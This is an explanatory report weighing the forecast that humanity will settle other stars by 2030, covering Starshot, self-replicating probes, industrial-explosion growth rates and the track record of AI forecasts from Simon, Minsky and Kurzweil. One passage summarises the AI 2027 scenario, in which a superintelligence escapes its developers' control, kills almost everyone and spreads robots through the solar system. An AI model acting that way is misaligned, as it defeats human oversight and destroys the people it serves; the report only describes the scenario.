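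Ten minutes at 100 gigawatts comes to about 17 gigawatt-hours, less than a large power station produces in a day. Delivering that energy so quickly is much harder. No single laser could be powerful enough, so engineers would have to combine the beams of many smaller ones. So far they have done this with tens of lasers in a laboratory. Turbulence in the atmosphere would also distort the beam. Correcting for that would take millions of adjustments a second, which Starshot's executive director, Pete Worden, and his co-authors thought might be the largest technical hurdle.

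The sail should be about four metres wide, weigh a gram and survive acceleration of up to 40,000 times Earth's gravity. Silicon nitride is the leading candidate for the material, but researchers have assembled it only at the scale of millimetres. The probe also has to send a signal home from more than four light-years away. The physicist Kelvin Long, who joined the project early, called communications the "elephant in the room".

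Long also put the price of laser power at about $100 a watt and said it had to fall to between one and five cents. For a 100-gigawatt array, that would cut the price from $10 trillion to $1–5 billion. He expected a launch in perhaps 30 or 40 years. A probe travelling at 20% of light speed would then take another 21 years to arrive, and its first signal would take more than four years to come back.

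Starshot is now on hold, as Worden confirmed to Scientific American, and most of the promised money never appeared. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the plan, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years.

Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects to this account. He says the first phase was only meant to look for problems that would make the idea unworkable and to find out whether credible solutions existed, and that it did so. He also says the project was paused in 2024 to restructure, not cancelled. He has a point about the research, since Scientific American also reports that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. Some of the work continues, and Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* (2026) describes a team designing a swarm of tiny probes with money from NASA and from Starshot's communications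 group. But neither side describes a project that is building a launcher, so a launch by 2030 looks very unlikely.

Centauri Dreams also describes an attempt to crowdfund a tiny, slow craft as a forerunner of missions to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. The craft would carry supporters' engraved names. It would be too small to track and would lose power after leaving the solar system. The project's technical report, dated July 2026, credits an automated physics-research system. If the craft flew before 2031, someone could announce that AI had helped launch the first ship to another star, but few people would call that settling the galaxy.

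### Self-replicating probes

The serious case for fast expansion depends on machines that copy themselves. A probe lands on an asteroid, mines it, and builds more probes, which leave for other stars and do the same. Its senders pay only for the first generation. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates that such probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Researchers mostly use these estimates to ask why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

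Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilization would have enough resources even for travel between galaxies. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can. An acorn of about one gram grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns, so they consider a 30-gram self-replicating machine reasonable.

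They would get power from the Sun, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the electricity to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where it would become mirrors and generators that send energy back for more mining. The plan assumes that turning each batch of rock into working collectors takes five years. Even so, by their figures, the first square kilometre would power the launch of enough material in five years to build several hundred more. Growth at this rate would use up the planet in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years.

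The "six hours" in the title is how long the completed collectors would then need to gather the energy to launch fusion-braked probes, at 80% of light speed, towards every galaxy they could reach. That time depends heavily on the replicator's weight. At 500 tonnes, the paper's upper limit, the launches would need 11,400 years of sunlight. That limit comes from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

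Armstrong and Sandberg did not mean any of this as a timetable, and expected self-replicating machines and AI to become available "over the next few millennia". A supporter of Hassabis could fairly answer that they wrote in 2013, and that AGI might do those millennia of research in a few years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is also more optimistic about the hardware, describing large self-replicating probes as feasible "within immediate human capacities". But the 31 years on Mercury are for digging and manufacturing after the design is complete. If machines processed each batch in one year instead of five, the same calculation would still give roughly a decade.

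### The industrial explosion

The equivalent argument for Earth is that AI and robots could replace human workers throughout industry, including in the factories that make robots. Production would no longer depend on the number of people, so it could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Researchers call this an industrial explosion, and they disagree mainly about how long it would take production to double each time.

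Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input–output tables, which record what each American industry buys from the others, to estimate how long the economy would take to produce a copy of its own equipment if labour cost nothing. In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he argues that output could double annually even under heavy regulation.

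In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with a doubling every week. They divide this growth into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom.

The difference between a year and a week matters enormously for 2030. Suppose the explosion begins at the start of 2029, which would already require AGI and capable robots by then:

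| Doubling time | Growth by the end of 2030 | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time for today's energy use to match the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly today's economy) | 7% | 200 years | 880 years |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 10 years | 44 years |
| 1 week | Up against physical limits | 10 weeks | 10 months |

With annual doubling, the world economy would be four times its present size at the end of 2030, but the 1,000-tonne ship with fusion brakes would still take more than half a year of the world's energy. After ten doublings, it would take less than a day's worth. An industrial explosion that began in 2030 could therefore provide enough energy to launch starships in about 2040, and a ship that left then at a tenth of light speed would arrive in the 2080s. This is a respectable argument that another star could be settled this century, but it fits the more distant dates that Hassabis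 later gave for star travel much better than it fits 2030.

Only something like weekly doubling would make the earlier date feasible, and there is little evidence that this is achievable. Bacteria and some other organisms reproduce quickly, so physics permits fast replication. But Armstrong and Sandberg knew of no way to engineer the smallest molecular assemblers, which the last phase would need.

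Figures for real factories are closer to Binder's. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. It also looks at wartime surges in production, including the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. If robot makers sped up as much, their output of four-legged robots would double about every five to eight months, and that of more established types every 10 to 16 months. The rest of the economy, including mines and power stations, would probably take longer to double.

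### Two forecasts that join AI to space

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes what 2030 might look like after such an explosion. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese developers race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) and lose control of it. By late 2029, drones are speeding up manufacturing on "the critical path to space exploration". The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and its robots begin "spreading throughout the solar system" as the new decade begins. By 2035 they have launched "trillions of tons of planetary material" and turned it into satellites around the Sun.

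*AI 2027* places its passage on space under the heading 2030, in the ending where developers slow down and keep control. After political upheavals dated "sometime around 2030", the "rockets start launching", and people settle the solar system and "prepare to go beyond".

Even the 2035 figure requires a huge economy. Lifting a trillion tonnes off the Moon takes at least 2.8 × 10^21 joules, nearly five years of the world's present energy use, and lifting it off Earth takes more than 20 times as much. An economy that doubled every year from 2028 would be 128 times as large by 2035, so launching from the Moon is not absurd if one accepts that growth rate.

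Kokotajlo and colleagues assume superintelligence by the end of 2027 in one ending and by April 2028 in the other, both earlier than Hassabis, in 2025, expected AGI. They then assume an automated economy that doubles in a year or less, but nobody leaves for another star in 2030 in either ending. One of the fastest detailed scenarios available therefore supports, at most, the claim that space industry will be growing by then.

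Critics doubt that it would grow so quickly. One expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay such a complete change. Kokotajlo's team has since written a slower scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy in this scenario still roughly doubles every year, so the team evidently hasn't abandoned fast industrial growth.

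OpenAI's Sam Altman published a vaguer forecast in June 2025, the month of Fortune's article about Hassabis. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered "by 2035", and that maybe the world would go from solving high-energy physics one year to "beginning space colonization the next year". He describes a small-scale version of the industrial explosion, in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way and those robots then run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots.

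Altman's date is five years later than the one attributed to Hassabis, he says "maybe", and he doesn't mention other stars. He seems to have had travel within the solar system in mind. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts Gen Z Will Work in Space Exploring* quotes him as saying later in 2025 that a student who graduates in 2035 "could very well be leaving on a mission to explore the solar system". The Moon is about 100 million times closer than Proxima, and a settlement there would satisfy the essay's wording.

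An industry that could build a starship would have to mine and manufacture in space, and companies are still at the stage of attempting landings. AIAA's *SpaceX Puts Mars Plans on Hold to Prioritize NASA Moon Effort* (2026) gives March 2027 as SpaceX's target for an uncrewed Moon landing. If "begin" requires only some industry in space, a supporter could argue that settlement has already begun, because SpaceX had launched 1,000 Starlink internet satellites in 2026 by mid-April, as Spaceflight Now reported, but those satellites are built on Earth.

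### What better design can speed up

Hassabis's argument assumes that a lack of ideas is the main thing keeping people from the stars. This is partly right. Starshot's founders listed about 30 problems, and a very capable AI might help with many of them, such as finding a better sail material or a way to keep the sail centred in the beam. Researchers already use computer simulations to compare sail designs. If AGI arrived tomorrow, Long's estimate of 30 or 40 years might well shrink.

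A better design could also remove some of the building work. A lighter sail needs a smaller laser, and a smaller replicator needs a smaller launcher. This is the strongest reason not to treat today's engineering estimates as fixed. However, engineers would still have to make and test the new sail to know that it works, and existing samples are a thousand times too narrow.

*AI 2027* acknowledges that when its superintelligent AI starts designing robots, "the bottleneck is physical", because people still have to buy equipment, assemble it and move it around. It expects the AI to need some experiments, though fewer than human engineers would. To justify a very fast conversion of car factories, it cites a remark by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that Elon Musk had built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though it takes the remark with "a massive grain of salt".

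Some tests are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. At a tenth of light speed, a crewed ship to Proxima has to work for 43 years without a delivery of spare parts. Engineers can age a component quickly with heat or radiation, but it is harder to speed up a test of whether a few hundred people and their crops can live in a sealed ship for decades. At that speed, a one-milligram grain of dust also hits with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT, and the only full test of a shield is to fly one that fast.

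Politics can also cause delay. A 100-gigawatt laser that can push a sail out of the solar system is also a weapon, and other governments would want a say before anyone switched it on.

AGI would also give people a reason to put off the launch, and the faster they expect it to improve engines, the stronger that reason is. A ship that leaves in 2030 at a tenth of light speed reaches the nearest star in about 2073. If engineers can double the speed by 2045, a ship that leaves then arrives first, in about 2066. Researchers who study interstellar flight call this comparison the wait calculation.

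Settlers would also want to know what their target planet was like. Principium's *Interstellar News* (2026) quotes the space writer Paul Gilster, who warns that any interstellar mission in the next 30 years or so "will essentially be shooting blind". He would first send a telescope to a region where the Sun's gravity acts as a lens, to examine the planet closely. That region starts about 650 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and a telescope travelling at Voyager 1's speed would take about 180 years to reach it.

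## Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and the early predictions of human-level AI

Hassabis also claims that human-level AI will arrive within five to ten years. Predictions like this go back to the 1950s, and several founders of AI research expected machines to match people within a few decades. Their predictions are the most obvious reference class for his, and critics still quote them when someone makes a new forecast.

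### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known forecasts of the period after helping to write a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted four achievements within ten years. Simon delivered the paper as a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline fell in November 1967. The wording below comes from the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

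| Prediction | By November 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | No | 1997 |
| A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | No | 1996, on a generous reading |
| A computer "will write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Probably not | Perhaps the 1990s |
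| "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about programs | No | Still not most theories |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, almost 30 years after the deadline. Deep Blue never held the official title, but the prediction made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing.

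Whether the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as "discovering" one. Simon and Newell's program, the Logic Theorist, proved a few simple theorems before its searches became far too slow, according to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases of the four-colour theorem, but they had designed the proof themselves. In 1996 a program called EQP found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about 60 years old, but a person had thought of the conjecture.

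In the speech, Simon said a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that "a competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting. That is weaker than the "considerable aesthetic value" he predicted critics would recognize, and he didn't say how many critics had to agree. The best later candidates for fulfilling the prediction are David Cope's programs, which by the 1990s were writing pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners thought were by Bach.

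Psychologists were slow to take up the fourth idea. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The view that the mind is a kind of computer spread after psychologists got personal computers in the late 1970s, but a psychologist can hold that view without writing theories as programs.

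If "will" means 100%, each of the four predictions has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Simon, however, called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails with a computer scientist, and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He wrote this a year after Deep Blue's victory, and was presumably giving himself credit for what happened while ignoring the 1967 date, which would have misled anyone who planned around it.

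Some people objected at once, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, who called it "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining the terms. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* also offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", under which they should never make negative predictions.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

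None of the four predictions was about human-level AI. Simon did say in the speech that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but the only timeframe he gave was "in a visible future".

Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, quotes Simon as writing in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1980, no machine could clean a house or hold an ordinary conversation.

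Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and in services that require personal contact. But comparative advantage concerns what each party does relatively well. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, and people could likewise keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what it would be economical to have them do. The passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment much more than his forecast about machines.

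Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016. In 1967 he went further and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. "Substantially solved" is vague, but Deep Blue, the most celebrated machine of 1997, could only play chess.

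A third forecaster, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, was more careful. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. That date was 24 years away, compared with 20 years for his 1959 guess.

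In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but the quotation may not be genuine. It appeared in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, an experimental robot at Stanford. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells Shakey's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

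Minsky's denial doesn't settle the matter. Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. Minsky also recalled thinking at the time that AI would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. Still, the 1967 prediction, which Minsky published himself, is evidence that he was too optimistic.

### From proofs and chess to everything else

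Simon explained in his speech why he was so confident. Computers could already solve what he called well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. A sick-leave policy has to be worked out in words, for example, and the goal of improving a school system is vague. Simon believed that people solve such problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb about which steps are worth trying, and that he and Newell had shown how to program them. The Logic Theorist searched for a proof by comparing its current position with the goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference.

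Simon also listed a program that learned to tell two letters apart, another that played fairly good checkers, and a third that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. He warned that such examples were "still very few".

The forecasts assumed that the same principles would apply to everything else people do. Chess seemed a good place to find them because, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. Most also expected to find out how people think within years.

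One obstacle was the number of possibilities. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 35^4, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead means considering more than 2 trillion. Heuristics reduce these numbers, but a rule that helps with logic is usually no use in chess. Faster computers eventually overcame the problem for chess, but Deep Blue's victory brought machines little closer to doing anything else. This is strong evidence against the idea that chess contained the essence of intelligence.

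Perception, language and common sense were harder because nobody could write down the rules. People recognise a face or follow a joke without knowing how they do it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1961 that a computer can imitate another machine only if someone can describe that machine exactly, and nobody could describe the brain. He also thought that first-rate translation would require a computer with at least some primitive notion of meaning. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

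The computers of the time were also extremely weak. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

Some people noticed these problems at the time. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked Minsky, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965, which Muehlhauser expected to be poor but found largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of studying the field, but would probably have agreed with Shannon after more than 40.

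By 1972, at least, such optimism was not typical of researchers. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that year, 17 expected human-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50, according to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of these forecasts had yet to be proved wrong. The 50-year deadline has since passed, so only 26 of the 63 forecasts, or about 41%, are still open.

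### The collection of 95 predictions

People tend to remember the most embarrassing forecasts, so a few famous ones can't show how forecasters did in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, had collected them from literature published since 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

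Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster had given one, and the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. This required some judgement, because "within about 100 years" could become 50 years even if the speaker may have meant something close to 100.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. Armstrong and Sotala used them to test two popular claims about AI forecasters. The first is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always predict AI in about 20 years. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That is a large share for a ten-year window, but almost two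 thirds of the forecasts fell outside it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 62 experts and 33 non-experts had given almost the same spread of dates, and concluded that expertise added nothing. This result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column on how each forecaster arrived at a date instead. In that column, "expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, who wrote the disputed Life article, appeared in the "expert" group.

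Both men accepted the correction. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, had sorted the forecasters by field, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group's forecasts lay:

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

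Some of these groups are small, but they clearly differ. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", and it was strongest among futurists and people who had chosen to work on general AI. The table doesn't show which group was most accurate, because none of the forecasts had come true.

AI Impacts had already cleaned up the collection before Grace reported the error. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey averages, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. The group added some missing forecasts, which brought the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. When the group interpreted the forecasts itself, the median for those made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

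The sample is still narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from the field's pioneers, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviewees included Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder.

Bellman's joke about never making negative predictions describes a real bias. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, who may never mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The original collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not his opponent's.

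To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates that were later by less than a decade. A second and possibly larger bias is that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes their predictions too early by "roughly decades".

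### Why AI seems to stay 20 years away

Forecasts made before and after 2000 look similar, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The share of forecasts predicting AI within any given number of years differs between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The early optimism was therefore probably real, at least among people who made public predictions.

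It is less clear that people have been saying "20 years" ever since. Muehlhauser notes that the collection contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one narrow commercial job such as configuring computer orders.

A forecaster can keep predicting that AGI is the same number of years away and still be consistent, although this may suggest that she is ignoring new evidence. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of getting through 20 years without it is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so her median date is 20 years away. If ten years pass without AGI and her estimate is still 3.4% a year, her median date will again be 20 years away.

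In practice she should probably revise the 3.4%. Ten years without AGI are a reason to lower it, and visible progress is a reason to raise it. The two could cancel out for a while, but if her median stays 20 years away for several decades, it's more likely that she isn't looking at the evidence.

### Whether past failures count against present forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 of the forecasts they collected had already failed, and that these had a similar spread to the whole collection. They inferred that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts argues that this inference is wrong, because short-range forecasts have more time to fail.

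Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 a third of forecasters said AI was 10 years away, a third said 20 and a third said 30. By the end of 2010, all the 10-year forecasts would have failed, along with two thirds of the 20-year forecasts and one third of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures would be 10-year forecasts, even though people had chosen their dates in the same way each time. If the failed forecasts instead have the same mix of time horizons as the whole collection, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones. AI Impacts counts the similarity between forecasts made before and after 2000 as "some mark against current methods", provided the earlier methods were bad.

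A more basic problem with learning from these failures is that any forecast of AGI that comes due before AGI arrives must fail, however good the forecaster's reasoning. An unbroken record of failure is therefore equally likely whether AGI is two years away or two hundred.

Chess shows how misleading such a record can be. If Simon had renewed his chess prediction every November, each time allowing another ten years, the 30 forecasts from 1957 to 1986 would all have failed and the ten from 1987 to 1996 would all have come true. In late 1987 a sceptic could have pointed to 21 expired forecasts, all wrong, and wrongly concluded that the newest would fail too.

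Simon wouldn't have deserved much credit. He would have been right 10 times out of 40, and because he said "will" each time, his Brier score would have been 0.75, worse than the 0.25 of someone who said 50% every year.

Simon, Minsky and Good knew the technology as well as anyone and were still wrong by decades, so expertise alone doesn't justify a confident date. Simon and Minsky also took success on tasks that suited computers as a sign that success on the other tasks was close, a mistake readers can look for in newer forecasts.

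Some of the old objections no longer apply, since machines now translate text and recognise images well. Whether anyone can predict when researchers will solve the remaining problems depends partly on whether those problems need what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind" or "insight". People are fairly good at estimating how long a project will take if it needs only work and money (grind), but very bad at it if it needs a new idea (insight). By Hassabis's own estimate, there is a 50/50 chance that his date depends on insight.

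## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Simon and Minsky guessed when machines would match people, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, tried to calculate it. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil explains that he began collecting data on technology in about 1980 so that his inventions would reach the market at the right time. In a book he wrote during the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made more than a hundred predictions each for 2009 and 2019, and others for 2029 and 2099, and few other forecasters have given critics so many dated claims to check.

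### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's basic idea is that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expresses this for computers with two quantities: *V*, the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*:

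*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Better computers add to knowledge faster, and more knowledge leads to better computers. *V* therefore doubles again and again in the same length of time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds *N*, the money spent on computing, which also grows exponentially. With d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*, the doubling time itself gets shorter, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay simplifies to something slower, but his equations do imply a double exponential and his final formula is one.)

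To support this, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. *Merging of Mind and Machine*, in Scientific American, includes the same figures. Kurzweil accepted that no single technology could sustain this growth, and expected transistors to stop shrinking steadily by 2019. But a new technology had always replaced the old one, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and he thought three-dimensional chips would come next.

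Kurzweil also applies his law of accelerating returns to the evolution of life, where it is much weaker. An asteroid could have delayed the appearance of intelligent animals by millions of years without breaking any law of nature. His calculation for AI depends only on the part of the law that covers computers.

Kurzweil estimates the computing power of the brain by multiplying three numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

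His fitted curve gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y*:

10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023, the year Kurzweil gives for $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the power of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race.

Kurzweil says that even a large error in his estimate of how much computation the brain does would move these dates by relatively few years, and his formula supports this. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than he estimates, the first crossing moves only to 2032. In 2005 he halved the estimate to 10^16, the figure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. This change brings the date forward by less than a year.

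The growth rate matters much more. Starting from 2.5 billion in 2000, computing power has to double about 23 times. That takes until 2023 if it doubles every year, and until 2046 if it doubles every two years.

The evidence that growth was speeding up is also open to question. Luu argues in *Futurist predictions* that Kurzweil fitted a curve to data from the silicon era plus one much older point, which bent the curve upwards. According to Luu, anyone who had talked to chip engineers at the time would have known that they expected growth to slow, because smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

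The crossing did not happen on time. In 2023 an $800 graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, could do about 4 × 10^13 calculations a second at standard precision, several hundred times fewer than Kurzweil's figure for the brain. At low precision, which is good enough for many neural networks, the card fell short by a factor of a few dozen. This second comparison is fairer to Kurzweil because his dates assumed low-precision arithmetic.

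### From computing power to 2029 and the universe

Kurzweil calls powerful enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledges that the software is the more controversial part of his forecast. His main plan for the software was to scan a brain and copy its design. He thought the most practical way to capture every detail was to send billions of tiny robots through the brain's blood vessels, and he expected the robots to be ready by 2030. That is a year after his date for human-level AI, so the robots would come too late to help meet it.

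Another of the routes he listed was to train large neural networks and then have them read all the world's literature. He expected such networks to be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century. That is fairly close to how companies built today's language models, and it may be the most impressive forecast in the essay. But he had no curve showing when it would work. The calculation gives a date for the hardware, and the extra years up to 2029 are his judgement about the software. DeepMind's founders had the same gap in their extrapolation.

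*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He calls this the singularity, a period when technology changes too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

Kurzweil's timeline in Computerwoche continues into the 22nd century, when this combined intelligence "begins to spread throughout the universe." That is at least 70 years later than the date Fortune attributed to Hassabis, though Kurzweil is probably the best-known optimist in the field. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the intelligence to spread as fast as information can travel. He left open whether the speed of light is an absolute limit, and suggested that a much greater intelligence might find a way around it. Nobody knows of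 a way to do this, and without one the limits on interstellar travel apply to machines as well as people.

### Four sets of marks

Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He marked the other 12 as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. He counted these 12 with the entirely correct ones to claim a success rate of 86%. An earlier tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* split the predictions into 108 and counted 102 as correct, or 94%.

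Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of 95 AI predictions, was not satisfied with the existing ratings. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he describes recruiting nine volunteers to rate the predictions again. He split those for 2009 into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated in random order from 1 (true) to 5 (false). One person rated all 172 and another only ten. Of the volunteers' 531 ratings, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". They could not decide on the other 11%.

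Volunteers on another website, Youtopia, were harsher. But they chose which statements to mark, so their results are less reliable.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they marked 12% "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

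| Who marked them | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (and 12% "partially correct") |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

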